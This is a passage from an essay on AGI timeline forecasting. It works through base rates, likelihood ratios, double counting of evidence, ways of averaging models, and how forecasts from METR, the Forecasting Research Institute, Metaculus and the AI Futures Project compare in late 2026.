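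News should change a forecast only to the extent that it was unexpected, so people could reasonably react differently to METR's report. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was further off. Zvi Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* because he had expected something similar. Outsiders also had worse information before November. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

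### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters can easily count compute growth twice, first in the base rate and again as evidence from present systems. With m at 300, switching from calendar years to compute trials raised the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.6 to 14 percent, multiplying the odds by 5.9. Someone who then treated compute growth as new evidence and multiplied the odds by 5.9 again would reach 49 percent with no new information.

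A forecaster who uses compute trials can still count test scores as evidence, but their weight depends on how likely they were given the amount of compute used. Compute trials don't already include the speed-up at Anthropic, since METR attributed very little of it to faster growth in compute. A forecaster could count the speed-up as extra trials in the coming years or as evidence that AGI is near, but counting it fully as both would overstate its importance.

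Sceptics can make the same mistake. The failures since 1956 have already lowered the probability to 2.6 percent, so sceptics can't use them again to argue that 2.6 percent is too high.

Benchmarks cause a less obvious kind of double counting, because scores on different tests tend to rise together. Suppose that one general skill helps with every test. There is an 80 percent chance that AI has this skill if AGI is coming by 2036, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. With the skill, AI has a 90 percent chance of passing each test, and without it, a 20 percent chance. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The chance of passing one test is then

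0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% if AGI is coming by 2036, and

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% if it isn't,

for a ratio of 1.6. If AI passes five tests, a forecaster who treats them as independent multiplies five such ratios and gets 10. The correct ratio is 2, because all that the five passes can do is establish that AI has the skill, which is only twice as likely if AGI is coming. Fifty more passes wouldn't raise it further. Starting from a first-trial probability of 1/100, the mistake turns an 11 percent chance of AGI by 2036 into 37 percent.

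A different kind of trial, such as Hong's test of models on real work, can therefore provide more evidence than another mathematics benchmark. Disappointing results are evidence too. If the models' failure to meet Epoch AI's standard was twice as likely in worlds without AGI by 2036 as in worlds with it, that failure should halve the odds of AGI by then.

Agreement between forecasting methods can mislead in the same way. Lifland and colleagues supplemented their November model with several simpler extrapolations, most of which put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. But several of these used METR's study of Anthropic or Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in those measurements could shift them all together.

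### Adjusting, averaging or starting again

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, recommends starting from a base rate and adjusting it. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner describe a family and ask whether it has a pet. A good forecaster first finds out what share of American households have pets, which was 62 percent, and only then considers this family's house and young son. People tend to stay close to the first number they think of, so Tetlock wants that number to have a sound basis.

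The same tendency could lead to errors in AGI forecasts. Details about one family might reasonably move an estimate of 62 percent by ten or twenty points, but strong evidence about AI might multiply the odds by ten or more. A forecaster who starts at 2.6 percent and cautiously adds a few points may not have updated enough. Calculating in odds helps because the forecaster has to state how strong the evidence is.

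Many people use several methods and average the answers. Kokotajlo complains in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people take an outside view, add an inside view if they feel expert enough, and weight the two by intuition. He says that Tetlock doesn't recommend this and that the forecasting tournaments don't support it.

An average makes sense if the forecaster doesn't know which of several models is right. If one model gives AGI by 2036 a 2.6 percent chance, another gives it 60 percent, and each is equally likely to be right, the average is 31 percent. But some forecasters take the geometric average of the odds, which gives 17 percent. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts, mostly from 2022 and earlier, and warned that its combined date was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the averaging method. One of its staff gave Davidson's prior half the weight among formal models, and another gave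 it 8 percent. The weighted average of the models had a median of 2089, while a separate average of judgment-based forecasts had a median of 2045.

Weights should also change as models' predictions succeed or fail, which is difficult with a base rate for AGI. Davidson's prior doesn't assign probabilities to test scores, so a forecaster can't compare its accuracy with that of a model that does. Averaging can also be too cautious. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and a return to the old one. The fast trend continued, and his forecasts were too low. But that was only one period, and his choice was sensible at the time.

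A forecaster can also drop the base rate once a good causal model exists. Astronomers predict eclipses from the orbits of the Earth and Moon, and the average number of eclipses per year adds nothing. They can rely on their model because its predictions have been right many times. The AI Futures Project's model is much newer, and its dates have moved a lot. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains how Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. By August it was November 2027. The group deserves credit for publicly revising in both directions, but a model that changes this quickly isn't yet a reason to ignore base rates and other evidence.

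### Who bears the burden of proof?

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder that published Davidson's report, asks how good the evidence for AGI this century has to be. He starts from the common reaction that the idea is too wild to believe, and suggests that such reactions usually rest on a simple way of looking at the question that makes the claim seem unlikely. For example, very few start-ups become the next Google, so a founder who expects to do so needs to explain why their company is different.

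One base-rate argument about AI is that few centuries can be the most important in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, a given century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that this century is unusual even without considering AI in detail, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. Davidson's report gives a much more favourable starting point, and Karnofsky concludes from it that the remaining burden of proof isn't enormous.

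Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Davidson's central figures for AGI by the same years were 8, 13 and 20 percent. To move from Davidson's numbers to Karnofsky's, the evidence must be at least 1.3 times as likely if AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The ratio is about 7 for 2060 and 8 for 2100. These ratios are modest, so Karnofsky's conclusion holds for the claims he made if one accepts Davidson's inputs.

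It gives much less support to people who now expect AGI within a year or two. With m at 300, even odds of AGI by the end of 2028 require a ratio of 185. Karnofsky said that the world economy's steady recent growth made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. But confident sceptics who go from 2.6 percent to 0.1 percent also need evidence that is 27 times more likely if AGI does not arrive by 2036 than if it does.

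Karnofsky also objects to rejecting every claim that sounds wild or that no established field of experts supports. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and this rule would reliably lead them to deny it. The rule could still be right for nearly everyone else who applies it, so its value depends on how much harm comes from missing the exception. Karnofsky thinks the stakes here are too high to rely on it.

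### Forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts differ partly because people are predicting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most members of its panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Together, these imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050. People who quote 2050 as the experts' date usually omit that it assumes AGI arrives before 2100.

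TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI even odds by 2033. By late July, Metaculus itself showed forecasts of October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the site's definition of AGI as too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific insights. Metaculus also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

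Most of the AI Futures forecasts are for earlier milestones. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for an "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. A company could reach that point years before AI could do most other jobs. In November, however, the three and their colleagues also forecast AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to AGI as Davidson defines it. They gave it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

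The table shows how strong the evidence must be to move from the probability given by Davidson's formula to each forecast, assuming no AGI by the end of 2026. It treats the events being forecast as if they were all AGI.

| Forecast | Probability | Ratio from 1/300 | Ratio from 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 40% by 2050 | 10 | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 40% by 2047 | 12 | 5 |
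| Metaculus, early 2026 | 50% by 2033 | 53 | 24 |
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | 35–65% by the end of 2027 | 200–690 | 90–310 |

With compute trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the ratios in the third column are about one-sixth as large. AI Futures still needs a ratio of at least 34.

The groups also weigh recent progress very differently. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2030. The first forecast implies a doubling every seven months, but the second implies one only about every twenty months, so the experts expected a sharp slowdown. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

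Lifland and colleagues give recent trends much more weight. Their simplest model takes the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the speed-up in August at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20. The wait is then

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. If the speed-up was only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait is about 44 months and the date moves to 2030. The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Lifland and colleagues argue that even if staff exaggerate, the growth rate is still informative as long as they don't exaggerate more each time.

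The November forecast will be testable much sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's, but one outcome would be much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that AI better than top experts will arrive by the end of 2027, and another, using Davidson's formula with m at 300, gives 0.3 percent. If such AI arrives by then, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by a factor of 185, whereas if it doesn't, the evidence would favour the second by a factor of only 2.
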